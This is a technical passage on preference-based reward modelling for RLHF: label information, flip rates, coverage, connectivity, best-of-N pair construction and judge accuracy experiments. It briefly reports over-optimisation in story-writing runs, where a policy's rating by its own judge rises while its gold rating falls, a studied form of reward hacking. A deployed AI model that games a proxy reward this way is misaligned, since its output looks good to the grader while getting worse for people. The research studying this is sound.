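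### Judges that reason and judges that answer directly

The theory of reward variance mostly concerns slow learning, but Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges usually led to policies with lower peak performance.

The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained on labels from the 32-billion-parameter gold judge to pick the better of two stories. Some were trained to give the correct verdict directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct final verdicts. At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate on held-out pairs of human-written stories.

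The team then used each judge to train policies. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the team updated the policy with DPO. They repeated this with the updated policy for about 460 steps. The gold judge rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows the Elo lead of the best policy trained with the direct judge over the best one trained with the reasoning judge.

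| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. But the intervals reflect only variation from the choice of comparisons, and repeating the training could change the results by more. Averaging each run's five best ratings, instead of taking the single peak, gives the same seven out of eight.

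One run trained a policy with 4 billion parameters using a reasoning judge of the same size. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, a case of ordinary over-optimisation. At step 460, a policy trained with an untrained copy of the judge had a slightly higher gold rating, 542, though it had been well behind ten steps earlier. Ratings can evidently jump by more than 100 points between neighbouring measurements, but a fall of 300 is harder to dismiss as noise.

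In a separate test, the team trained policies with versions of the same reasoning judge from several stages of its training. The version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than the final version, which was 82.3% accurate.

### How far the result depends on the gold judge

Raychev and colleagues caution that the gold judge is a Qwen3 model that answers directly, so it may share preferences with the direct judges that are unrelated to writing quality. They had another, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies of each kind. It chose the direct judge's policy 42 times (52.5%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 63%). The count was 25 out of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter judge and 17 out of 40 with the 4-billion-parameter one. This check doesn't confirm that the direct judges' policies have an advantage, though a modest one could still be real.

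Stories could be rated highly and still lack variety. In the setting where the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the direct judge began with the same line. A human who read more than one of them would probably have rated them lower than the gold judge did.

The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference matters, and reasoning may still be useful in a judge. The reasoning judges may also have lost their lead in accuracy once the stories came from a changing policy instead of from people.

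Lai and colleagues report a smaller, partial example. Training an 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct labels raised its accuracy on pairs from *RewardBench 2* from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained with it averaged 57.6 over eight tests, compared with 58.1 for a policy trained with the original judge. The loss came from mathematics, science, coding and precise instruction following, while scores rose by 2 to 7 points on all three tests of general conversation. The training prompts came from a public chatbot site, so the more accurate judge improved roughly what it was meant to improve, but its accuracy score didn't measure the losses elsewhere.

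### Speed and the best reachable policy

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, where there is no learning for it to slow down.

A perfectly accurate reward model gives its highest score to the truly best response, so it sets the right target for reinforcement learning. But the policy may not get close to that target before the compute budget runs out or a KL penalty outweighs small differences in score. Within a fixed budget, a less accurate reward model whose scores are more spread out can therefore train a better policy, though the ranking may reverse if training continues. In the Pythia experiments, policies trained with the perfectly accurate model also reached the same gain in gold reward with less KL divergence than those trained with less accurate models, a benefit that a plot against training time doesn't show.

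The two limits call for different remedies. If the proxy reward hardly rises, the reward model probably gives likely responses scores that are too close together, and the developer can look for better prompts, sample more responses or adjust the penalty. More comparisons would help only if they widened the gaps between those scores. If the proxy reward keeps rising while people like the responses less, the reward model is wrong about what the policy now writes, and faster learning would only make the responses worse sooner.

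The falling ratings in the story-writing experiment fit the second pattern. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 with its reasoning judge and then declined, which slow learning can't explain. These results are therefore evidence against using accuracy on a fixed test set to measure the limit. The best reachable result may still be set by accuracy on the policy's own responses, including the rare ones that training may make common. This claim is more plausible, but it is also easy to defend after the fact, because almost nobody measures that accuracy throughout training. Raychev and colleagues could not calculate it from their records, which didn't identify individual prompts and stories well enough to match the two judges' verdicts.

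## Theory of what a set of comparisons can teach

Each comparison is a noisy measurement of the difference in reward between two responses. Collecting more comparisons, choosing more informative pairs and reducing label errors all lower the same uncertainty about reward, so one calculation can put their effects on a common scale.

### The information in one label

Suppose one response to a prompt has a reward $\Delta$ higher than the other. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a labeller picks the better response with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. Now suppose that a random slip reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. The better response wins if the labeller favours it and no slip occurs, or if the labeller favours the other one and a slip does occur:

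$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $n$ labels on this pair, the share of wins estimates $q$ with a squared standard error of $q(1-q)/n$. To turn this into an error in $\Delta$, we divide by the square of the slope of $q$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $p(1-p)$, so the slope of $q$ is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,p(1-p)$. The squared standard error of $\Delta$ is then $1/(nI)$, where

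$$I = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

Statisticians call $I$ the Fisher information in one label. Without flips it reduces to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the two responses have equal rewards and falls to 0.105 when their rewards differ by 2. When one response nearly always wins, each further win adds little information about the size of the gap.

Dividing the information without flips by the information with them gives the factor by which flips raise the number of labels needed:

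$$1 + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

When 25% of labels are flipped, a near-tie needs four times as many labels as it would if no labels were flipped, and a pair with a reward difference of 2 needs about eight times as many. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate the reward difference with a standard error of 0.5.

| True difference | Better response wins, without flips | Labels, no flips | Labels, 10% flips | Labels, 25% flips |
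|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 25 | 64 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 | 89 | 310 |
| 4 | 98% | 226 | 2,030 | 9,840 |

Label errors most affect estimates of large reward differences, because the size of a large difference must be inferred from the rare comparisons that the worse response wins. At a difference of 4, the worse response should win about 2% of the time. If 25% of labels are flipped, it wins about 26% of the time, and nearly all of those wins are label errors.

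Label errors at rate $\varepsilon$ reduce the information in a comparison to at most $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of its error-free value, and to exactly that fraction when the two responses are tied. *CoAct* (2026) proves the same inequality for a whole dataset and traces the factor to earlier work on learning from noisy labels.

Accuracy measures only the order of two responses, which is easier to learn than the size of the gap between their rewards. For a reward difference of 2 and no flipped labels, the majority of three labels is right 96% of the time. With 25% of labels flipped, passing 95% still takes 17 labels, nearly six times as many.

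### Flips and ordinary disagreement

A label that names the worse response may be a slip or may reflect ordinary disagreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response sometimes wins even at a flip rate of zero, as in the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues. The rate of agreement between labellers can't separate the two causes. If all pairs were alike, 73% agreement would imply that the more popular response wins about 84% of the time. That could happen if careful labellers choose it with probability $p = 0.84$, or if $p = 0.925$ and 10% of labels are flipped.

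A reward model fitted without allowing for flipped labels learns $q$ instead of $p$, as *ROPO* (2024) proves for DPO. With enough labels and a flip rate below one half, the model still orders each pair correctly, but the reward differences shrink. At a flip rate of 25%, a true difference of 2 is learned as 0.80 and a true difference of 4 as 1.05. Smaller differences reduce the reward variance, which slows policy training.

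Because of this shrinkage, the labels also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A's true score is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, so A's is 4 above C's. With flipped labels, these gaps appear to be 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. No three scores can produce all of those gaps, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

If the developer knows the flip rate, putting $q$ into the loss instead of $p$ removes this bias. It doesn't restore the lost information, so the larger label counts in the table still apply. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known rate in its theory and tunes it by cross-validation in practice. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the rate from held-out comparisons, because an estimate from the training comparisons comes out too low. Even then, the labels can identify the rate only if it is below one half, because a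 flip rate of 30% with one reward function predicts the same labels as a rate of 70% with the sign of that function reversed.

### From one pair to a reward model

A reward model pools evidence across many different pairs, rather than relying on 300 labels of the same pair. It does this through features, which are numbers that describe a prompt $x$ and response $y$. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the weights to learn. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a last layer on top.

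A comparison then carries information only about the features in which the two responses differ. If $v_i$ is the difference in features for pair $i$ and $I_i$ is the information in its label, the dataset's total information about the weights is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\, v_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The number of comparisons sets how many terms the sum has, the choice of responses sets each $v_i$, and the flip rate lowers each $I_i$. For a new pair with feature difference $v$, the squared standard error of the predicted reward difference is about $v^{\top}\mathcal{I}^{-1}v$. This error is small only if the dataset contains enough pairs that differ in the same ways as the new pair.

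With a single feature, doubling its difference between the two responses quadruples the information from a label, as long as $I_i$ stays the same. But a larger feature difference usually widens the reward gap too, which lowers $I_i$. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) therefore recommends pairs with both a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome. If the feature has a weight of 1 and no labels are flipped, the most informative pair has a reward difference of about 2.4. With 25% of labels flipped, the best difference drops to about 1.6, and a label on the best pair gives about an eighth as much information as it would without flips.

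With many features, two responses can be nearly tied and still differ a lot. One may be more accurate and the other friendlier, and a label on that pair shows how people trade accuracy against tone. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on this intuition and selects near-ties for labeling. But two nearly identical responses are also a near-tie, and a label on them provides almost no information.

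### Coverage, and a case where plain fitting fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this picture into a guarantee for linear rewards. They bound the typical error (the root mean square) in the reward differences of the compared pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}},$$

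where $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ that the assumed limits on features and weights allow. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

This guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs in the dataset. If the policy moves to responses of another kind, it needs a coverage condition, which requires the comparisons to vary in the features that distinguish the best policy's responses. Zhu and colleagues use four responses to show what can happen when the comparisons vary too little in some other feature. To make their example concrete, suppose one feature marks a made-up fact and the other a friendly tone.

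| Response | Made-up fact | Friendly tone | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and they give a very precise estimate of the value of a friendly tone. The only evidence about made-up facts is the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 wins it 27% of the time, by chance under the Bradley–Terry model. When it does, the fitted reward model scores made-up facts as good, and a policy that maximises its score picks response 1 or 2. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 never help. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1 and settles at about 0.27 for large $n$.

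A pessimistic estimate succeeds on the same data. It assigns each response the lowest reward that is plausible given the labels, and the policy picks the response with the highest such value. Responses 1 and 2 might have very low rewards, since a single label gives little information about the effect of made-up facts. Response 4 differs from response 3 only in tone, whose effect can be estimated well from the dataset, so the policy picks response 4 even though nobody compared it with another response. The loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

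In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the error bound multiplied by a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy's responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. For developers who can choose new pairs, Zhu and colleagues suggest picking those whose feature difference the existing data cover least well. They also show that splitting a ranking of several responses into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, still leads to the right weights, though fitting the whole ranking at once uses the labels more efficiently.

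Exact pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical substitute, but it is imperfect because it penalises responses that the reference policy rarely produces, whereas pessimism penalises features that the comparisons barely measured. If the reference policy often makes up facts and few comparisons test for this, the KL penalty offers little protection.

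### Margin and connectivity

The bound on the policy's loss doesn't directly give the reward model's accuracy. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive it from two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the true difference in reward between its responses. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine differences among the test responses.

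To calculate connectivity, consider two candidate reward functions $f$ and $g$, and write $\Delta_f$ for the difference that $f$ assigns to a pair. Then

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}\,(f-g)}.$$

The variance is taken over responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. A low $\lambda$ means that two reward functions can nearly agree on every compared pair and still disagree widely on the test responses, so the labels can't show which of the two is right.

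Suppose 16 responses are split into two groups of eight, with many comparisons within each group and none between them. If each response has its own free score, connectivity is zero. The labels determine the order within each group but not the gap between the groups, so the order of the 64 cross-group pairs, out of 120 pairs, has to be guessed. For linear rewards, connectivity is how much the compared pairs vary in the direction of feature space where they vary least. In the example with made-up facts, that amount is $1/n$ for the neglected feature, so each extra comparison of the usual kind lowers connectivity as fast as it adds data.

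A reward model orders a pair correctly if its error in the difference is smaller than the margin. So for any threshold $k$, a mistake requires either a margin below $k$ or an error of at least $k$. The chance of such an error is at most the average squared error divided by $k^2$, and poor connectivity inflates the average squared error. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\text{margin}| \ge k\big) - \frac{E}{k^2\,\lambda}.$$

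$E$ falls as the number of comparisons grows and is larger for more flexible reward models. Pukdee and colleagues assume no labels are flipped. Flipped labels would raise $E$ because each label would carry less information.

Pairs with wide margins are thus easier to order, but according to the earlier calculation, labels on near-ties are more informative. These results are consistent because margin matters most for the pairs used to test the model, while information matters for the pairs used to train it. Training on a near-tie can sharpen the estimate of a weight that later determines the order of many easy pairs.

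The team tested the theory with small neural networks on 16 artificial items whose true scores they knew. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when comparisons were few, most of all on the closest pairs. In another test they varied the rejected responses from very bad to nearly as good as the chosen ones, and both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

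Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, also find that clear preferences speed up learning. In a simulation with about 16,000 training comparisons, they set the win probability for a share of the pairs to random values between 40% and 60%, regardless of the true rewards. Decisions based on the fitted model got worse as this share grew. The researchers suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But the experiment replaced clear differences with near coin tosses, which resembles a high flip rate, so it doesn't show that labels on pairs with truly similar rewards do harm.

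### Four datasets of equal size

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for real preference data. They froze the embeddings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested every version on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model labeled the test pairs.

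| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the number of pairs held fixed, changing the dataset changed accuracy by eight points. Under Bai and colleagues' formula, the same gain would take over 200 times as many labels. This comparison is only rough because the two setups differ so much, but it suggests how much the choice of pairs can matter.

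HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which may explain their low connectivity to a general test set. SHP performs better than both, despite having the narrowest margins. UltraFeedback performs best, with lower connectivity than SHP but wider margins.

This pattern agrees with the theory, though four datasets are too few to confirm it. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because the test pairs come from it. The datasets differ in who labelled them, and agreement with the Skywork model may depend on that. The margins in the table come from the fitted reward models because the true margins are unknown, so label errors could have changed them. PKU-SafeRLHF matches HH-RLHF within the margin of error despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

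According to the same work, the Bradley–Terry model can always fit a dataset if, for each prompt, the process that produces the chosen response is independent of the one that produces the rejected response. It may fail if someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one. In a simulation that deliberately violated the model, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the model held. Most of that remaining error would persist however many more comparisons were labelled.

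### Differences that labellers overlook

A random slip is as likely to spoil one comparison as another. Real labellers are more likely to miss some differences than others, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from pair to pair. The log-odds of picking the better response become

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = b + a\,\Delta,$$

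where $a$ measures how much of the true difference affects the choice and $b$ is a bias unrelated to it, for example towards the first response shown. Ordinary Bradley–Terry labels have $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

The information in one label about $\Delta$ is now $a^2 q(1-q)$. For a near-tie without bias, low attention has the same effect as random flips with $a = 1-2\varepsilon$, so $a = 0.5$ loses as much information as a 25% flip rate. The two models differ for wide gaps, because only flips limit the win rate to $1-\varepsilon$.

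An even split of votes can therefore mean that the responses are about equally good, or that labellers can't see which is better. Suppose one response is better by 2, and we want to identify it with at least 95% reliability. Xing proves that this takes at least 2 labels with full attention, 82 with $a = 0.1$, and about 8,100 with $a = 0.01$. If $a$ is zero, no number of labels is enough.

Those figures assume that the developer knows $a$ and $b$. In practice nobody does, so even unlimited labels determine only the sum $b + a\Delta$. A response that wins 50.5% of a million votes could be better by 0.02 if labelers give full attention, or by 2 if $a = 0.01$. If $b$ reflects a consistent preference for a familiar format, a Bradley–Terry reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still score the format as quality.

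When labellers notice some differences more than others, a reward model can rank responses in the wrong order even if the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Let responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose labellers see the difference between B and C fairly well but barely notice what makes A better, so that A beats each of the others 52.5% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, and this wrong ranking becomes more certain as more labels are collected.

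Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of chatbots. If a single score per chatbot explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of chatbots would add up to zero. The part that didn't was 4.2% of the total variation, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone. Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, so the votes don't quite fit one score per chatbot. But Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters can produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that limited attention caused it.

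If attention is the problem, giving labellers better conditions may help more than collecting extra labels. When two responses are nearly tied, doubling $a$ has the same effect as collecting four times as many labels, so giving labellers twice as much time would be worthwhile if it doubled what they noticed. Nobody has yet measured how $a$ depends on time or tools in this setting.

### How loose the bounds are for large networks

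The formula for one label is exact under its assumptions, but the guarantees for whole datasets are much looser, mainly because they allow for the worst case at every step.

In the bound for linear rewards, the number of comparisons needed grows with $1/\gamma^2$. This factor is about 3,200 if no two responses differ by more than 4 in reward, and nearly 500 million if they can differ by 10, even if such pairs are rare. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that one response often clearly dominates another in practice, which makes earlier guarantees of this kind useless. It gives an algorithm that chooses which comparisons to collect as it learns, so that the number needed does not grow exponentially with the reward range.

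The accuracy bound loses more tightness when it converts errors in reward differences into ranking mistakes. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with variance one, and a reward model's average squared error on reward differences is 0.02. If the errors are normal and independent, the model is 97% accurate. The bound guarantees only 65% with the best choice of $k$, even before any allowance for connectivity.

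Training a large reward model also adjusts all its layers, so its features change. Zhu and colleagues extended their error bound to such nonlinear reward functions, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more comparisons. They left removing this term as an open problem.

Luo and colleagues obtain a bound for deep networks that shrinks to zero, provided that the true reward is smooth and the comparisons connect all the responses well. However, the number of comparisons needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. With 10 inputs and a reward function that has about two well-behaved derivatives, halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons if preferences are as clear as possible, and about two million times as many without any assumption about clarity. With 4,096 inputs, the width of the frozen embeddings in the four-dataset test, the multiplier has more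 than 600 digits even if preferences are as clear as possible.

Yet 10,000 comparisons were enough for 82% accuracy on those embeddings, partly because the test used a linear reward, which is far easier to learn than an arbitrary smooth function. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the features of meaningful text fill only a small part of the available space. If so, the effective dimension is much smaller than 4,096, but the theory doesn't specify it, so a developer can't use these bounds to decide how many comparisons to buy.

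## Experiments on which responses to compare

A developer can still choose which responses to compare when the annotator and the number of comparisons are fixed. Researchers test how much this choice matters by changing only the pairs, retraining the reward model and measuring its accuracy. The annotator in these experiments is usually a large reward model, which applies the same standard to every pair.

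A label adds little information when the two responses are nearly the same or when one is obviously better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. In the first, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program, so the label is close to random. In the second, a user asks for a singer's home address. One response refuses and the other supplies an address, so nearly every labeller would pick the refusal.

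A rule for choosing pairs can do better by avoiding both near ties and wide gaps than by seeking out either. *Reviving The Classics* compared eight rules for picking up to 1,000 pairs per round from about 20,000 candidates, with a gold reward model labelling the chosen pairs. One rule picked the pairs that the current reward model scored most closely, and another picked those with the widest gaps. A third maximised the determinant of the information matrix $\mathcal{I}$, which favours pairs that differ in many ways and have an uncertain outcome. With three different language models, this third rule gave the most accurate rankings of 500 responses per test prompt and the most stable results.

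The near-tie rule improved most when it could pair responses to different prompts. Nearly tied responses to the same prompt are probably often near-copies, whereas responses to different prompts always differ in some way.

### Best-of-N pairs

Developers often construct pairs in a simpler way. A model writes N responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either a random one of the others or the worst of the N. With N = 2, both versions are the same as an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studied how N affects the reward model, assuming that the annotator always picks the response with the highest true reward.

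Let a response's rank $u$ again be the share of the model's responses that are worse, so that the best of N has rank density $Nu^{N-1}$. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that the rejected response is a fresh draw from the model, so its rank is uniform. Now take two responses with ranks $u$ and $u'$. When they meet in a pair, the odds that the response at $u$ is the chosen one are $Nu^{N-1}$ to $Nu'^{N-1}$. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns the logarithm of these odds:

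$$r(u) - r(u') = (N-1)\,\log\frac{u}{u'}.$$

The reward model therefore learns the right order of responses whatever N is, but a larger N widens the gaps between their scores. A response at rank 0.9 beats one at the median with odds of 1.8 to 1 for N = 2, 5.8 to 1 for N = 4 and about 6,700 to 1 for N = 16. With wider gaps, fewer comparisons should be enough to get the order right.

In practice, the rejected response comes from the same N responses as the chosen one, so it is never the better of the two. The reward model can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between their scores, and the formula holds only approximately. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the simplified case as N grows.

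The drawback of a large N is a narrower range of pairs. The table gives the average gap in rank and the share of pairs from two parts of the quality range, for both ways of choosing the rejected response.

| | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in rank, random rejected | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Average gap in rank, worst rejected | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Both below the median, either version | 25% | 6% | 0.0015% |
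| Both in the top tenth, random rejected | 1% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Both in the top tenth, worst rejected | 1% | 0.01% | practically none |

With N = 16, only one pair in 65,536 has both responses below the median, so a dataset of 8,192 comparisons would probably contain none. If the rejected responses are random, most pairs compare a top response with one of the others. If response A beats both B and C every time, those labels don't show whether B is better than C. If the rejected response is always the worst, even fewer pairs include a response from the middle of the range.

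In the terms of Pukdee and colleagues' earlier theory, a larger N widens margins but lowers connectivity. The new accuracy bound contains an error term proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is connectivity, so the net effect depends on how fast $\lambda$ falls. The theorem doesn't determine this rate, because its lower bound on $\lambda$ shrinks exponentially as N grows while its upper bound levels off. In the team's experiments, connectivity fell as N grew.

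### Large N with few comparisons, small N with many

The team first trained reward models on 16 artificial items, as in their earlier work. With few comparisons, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 comparisons onwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 comparisons its accuracy was up to 10 points higher than that of N = 8.

Changing N changed the label error rate as well as the range of pairs. In these runs the rejected item was a fresh draw, so it was sometimes better than the chosen one. With 16 equally likely items, this happens in about 32% of pairs for N = 2 and 9% for N = 8. Part of the early advantage of a large N must therefore come from more accurate labels. N = 2 may catch up partly because these errors average out in a large dataset.

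The runs on real text avoid this problem because both responses in a comparison came from the same set of N responses to a prompt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model served as the annotator. The reward model was a linear layer on a frozen copy of the Llama model. Training on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 with N = 2, but required twice as many responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). Rejecting the worst response instead of a random one helped on small datasets and made little difference on large ones. Results with responses from three other models followed the same broad pattern but varied more when there were few comparisons.

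On real text, N = 2 never gave higher accuracy than the larger values. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that their UltraFeedback test pairs, which did not cover all responses evenly, depended less on connectivity. So the evidence that a large N can lower accuracy comes only from the artificial items, and on real text the reason to use a small N is that it saves computation.

They advise a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the bottleneck. Whether a large N saves labels depends on how the annotator finds the best response. They assume that a knockout tournament takes $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 responses has four rounds and 15 matches. If a person decides every match, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 take 30,720 judgements, nearly four times as many as 8,192 ordinary comparisons. The reward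 model would also train on only one pair per tournament, although all 15 matches would give usable labels. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many responses almost as quickly as the better of two, which is more plausible for images than for long answers.

### Filling the range between important pairs

Raising N widens all the gaps. A developer can also widen particular gaps by changing which responses the model writes. In the formula, the learned gap between two responses depends on their ranks, which are similar if few other responses fall between them in quality. The learned gap is then small even if their true rewards are far apart.

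Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend including plenty of responses that fall between those the reward model will later have to tell apart. For safety, these are flawed but harmless responses, which fall between dangerous and good ones. For mathematics, they are nearly correct solutions.

To test this, they made responses from one part of the quality range more or less common. Each part covered 30 percentiles of the annotator's scores, and they either raised its share of the responses from 30% to about 68% or lowered it to about 8%. They then trained reward models on 512 comparisons with N = 4 and a rejected response picked at random.

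- On a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose most when the lowest-scoring responses became more common. It fell when those responses became rarer, and fell substantially when the highest-scoring ones became more common.
- On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose when middle-scoring responses became rarer and fell when the highest-scoring ones became more common. The model's solutions already clustered around the typical score of a correct answer, so thinning out that cluster left more room for plausible mistakes.
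- On UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, making middle- or high-scoring responses more common lowered accuracy, and making them rarer raised it. The test pairs there span a wide range of quality, so a concentration of responses in one part leaves other parts thin.

The safety result is the clearest confirmation. In the other two cases, the explanation depends partly on where the scores fell, which a developer might not know in advance. The mathematics test is also a weaker measure of correctness than it seems. The annotator often scored wrong solutions above right ones, so the team kept only test pairs in which the right solution scored at least 2 points higher.

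The learned gap between two responses depends on where they rank as well as on the share of responses between them. Ranks 0.1 and 0.5 have 40% of the responses between them, as do ranks 0.5 and 0.9, but the formula gives gaps of $1.61(N-1)$ and $0.59(N-1)$. Extra responses near the bottom of the range therefore widen gaps more, which may be one reason low-scoring responses helped so much in the safety test. This imbalance comes from rejecting a random response. If the worst response is rejected instead, the corresponding formula gives both pairs a gap of about $2.2(N-1)$.

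### Pairs with dissimilar text

A developer with many unlabelled pairs can also select among them without scoring any responses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* defines the "information content" of a pair by how different the two texts are. It converts each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts a pair as highly informative if the cosine similarity of the embeddings is below 0.8. The HH-RLHF dataset contained many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback did.

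The team then compared training on highly informative pairs with training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. A reward model with 350 million parameters often did better with the informative pairs. For models with a billion parameters or more, the choice made little difference.

Text similarity is a crude measure of how much a reward model can learn from a label. Two solutions that differ in one digit have almost the same embedding, yet the model can learn from a label on them that the digit matters. Two responses can also be equally useful but worded very differently. Larger reward models may be better at learning from small differences, which would explain why they gained so little from the selection.

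### Weak and strong preferences

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons in different random orders. They measured the strength of each preference as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, averaged over the ten models. For about a quarter of the pairs, this average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher. The team then divided the training data into ten equal parts by strength and trained a new reward model with 7 billion parameters on each part.

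| Pairs used for training | Accuracy on validation pairs |
|---|---|
| Weakest 20% | Below chance |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Well above chance |
| Strongest 10% alone | Good, but not the best |

The result for the strongest pairs fits the idea that a reward model learns little from obvious comparisons. The training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned surface patterns. Accuracy improved a lot when they softened the labels, training the model to predict the chosen response with high probability instead of certainty.

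Many of the labels on the weakest pairs are probably mistakes. These are the pairs on which the ten models' scores contradict the label, so they are not necessarily close calls. GPT-4's choice matched the label on only 16.4% of the 500 weakest validation pairs, compared with 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero and 95.6% of the 500 strongest. Reversing the labels on the weakest training pairs also made those pairs useful.

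But sorting the pairs by strength also sorts them by which response won. Some of the weakest labels are probably ordinary upsets under the Bradley–Terry model, where the lower-scoring response was preferred, and a reward model trained only on upsets will do worse than chance. The experiment therefore shows that training only on labels that contradict the general pattern does harm, but not that near-ties are bad pairs to label.

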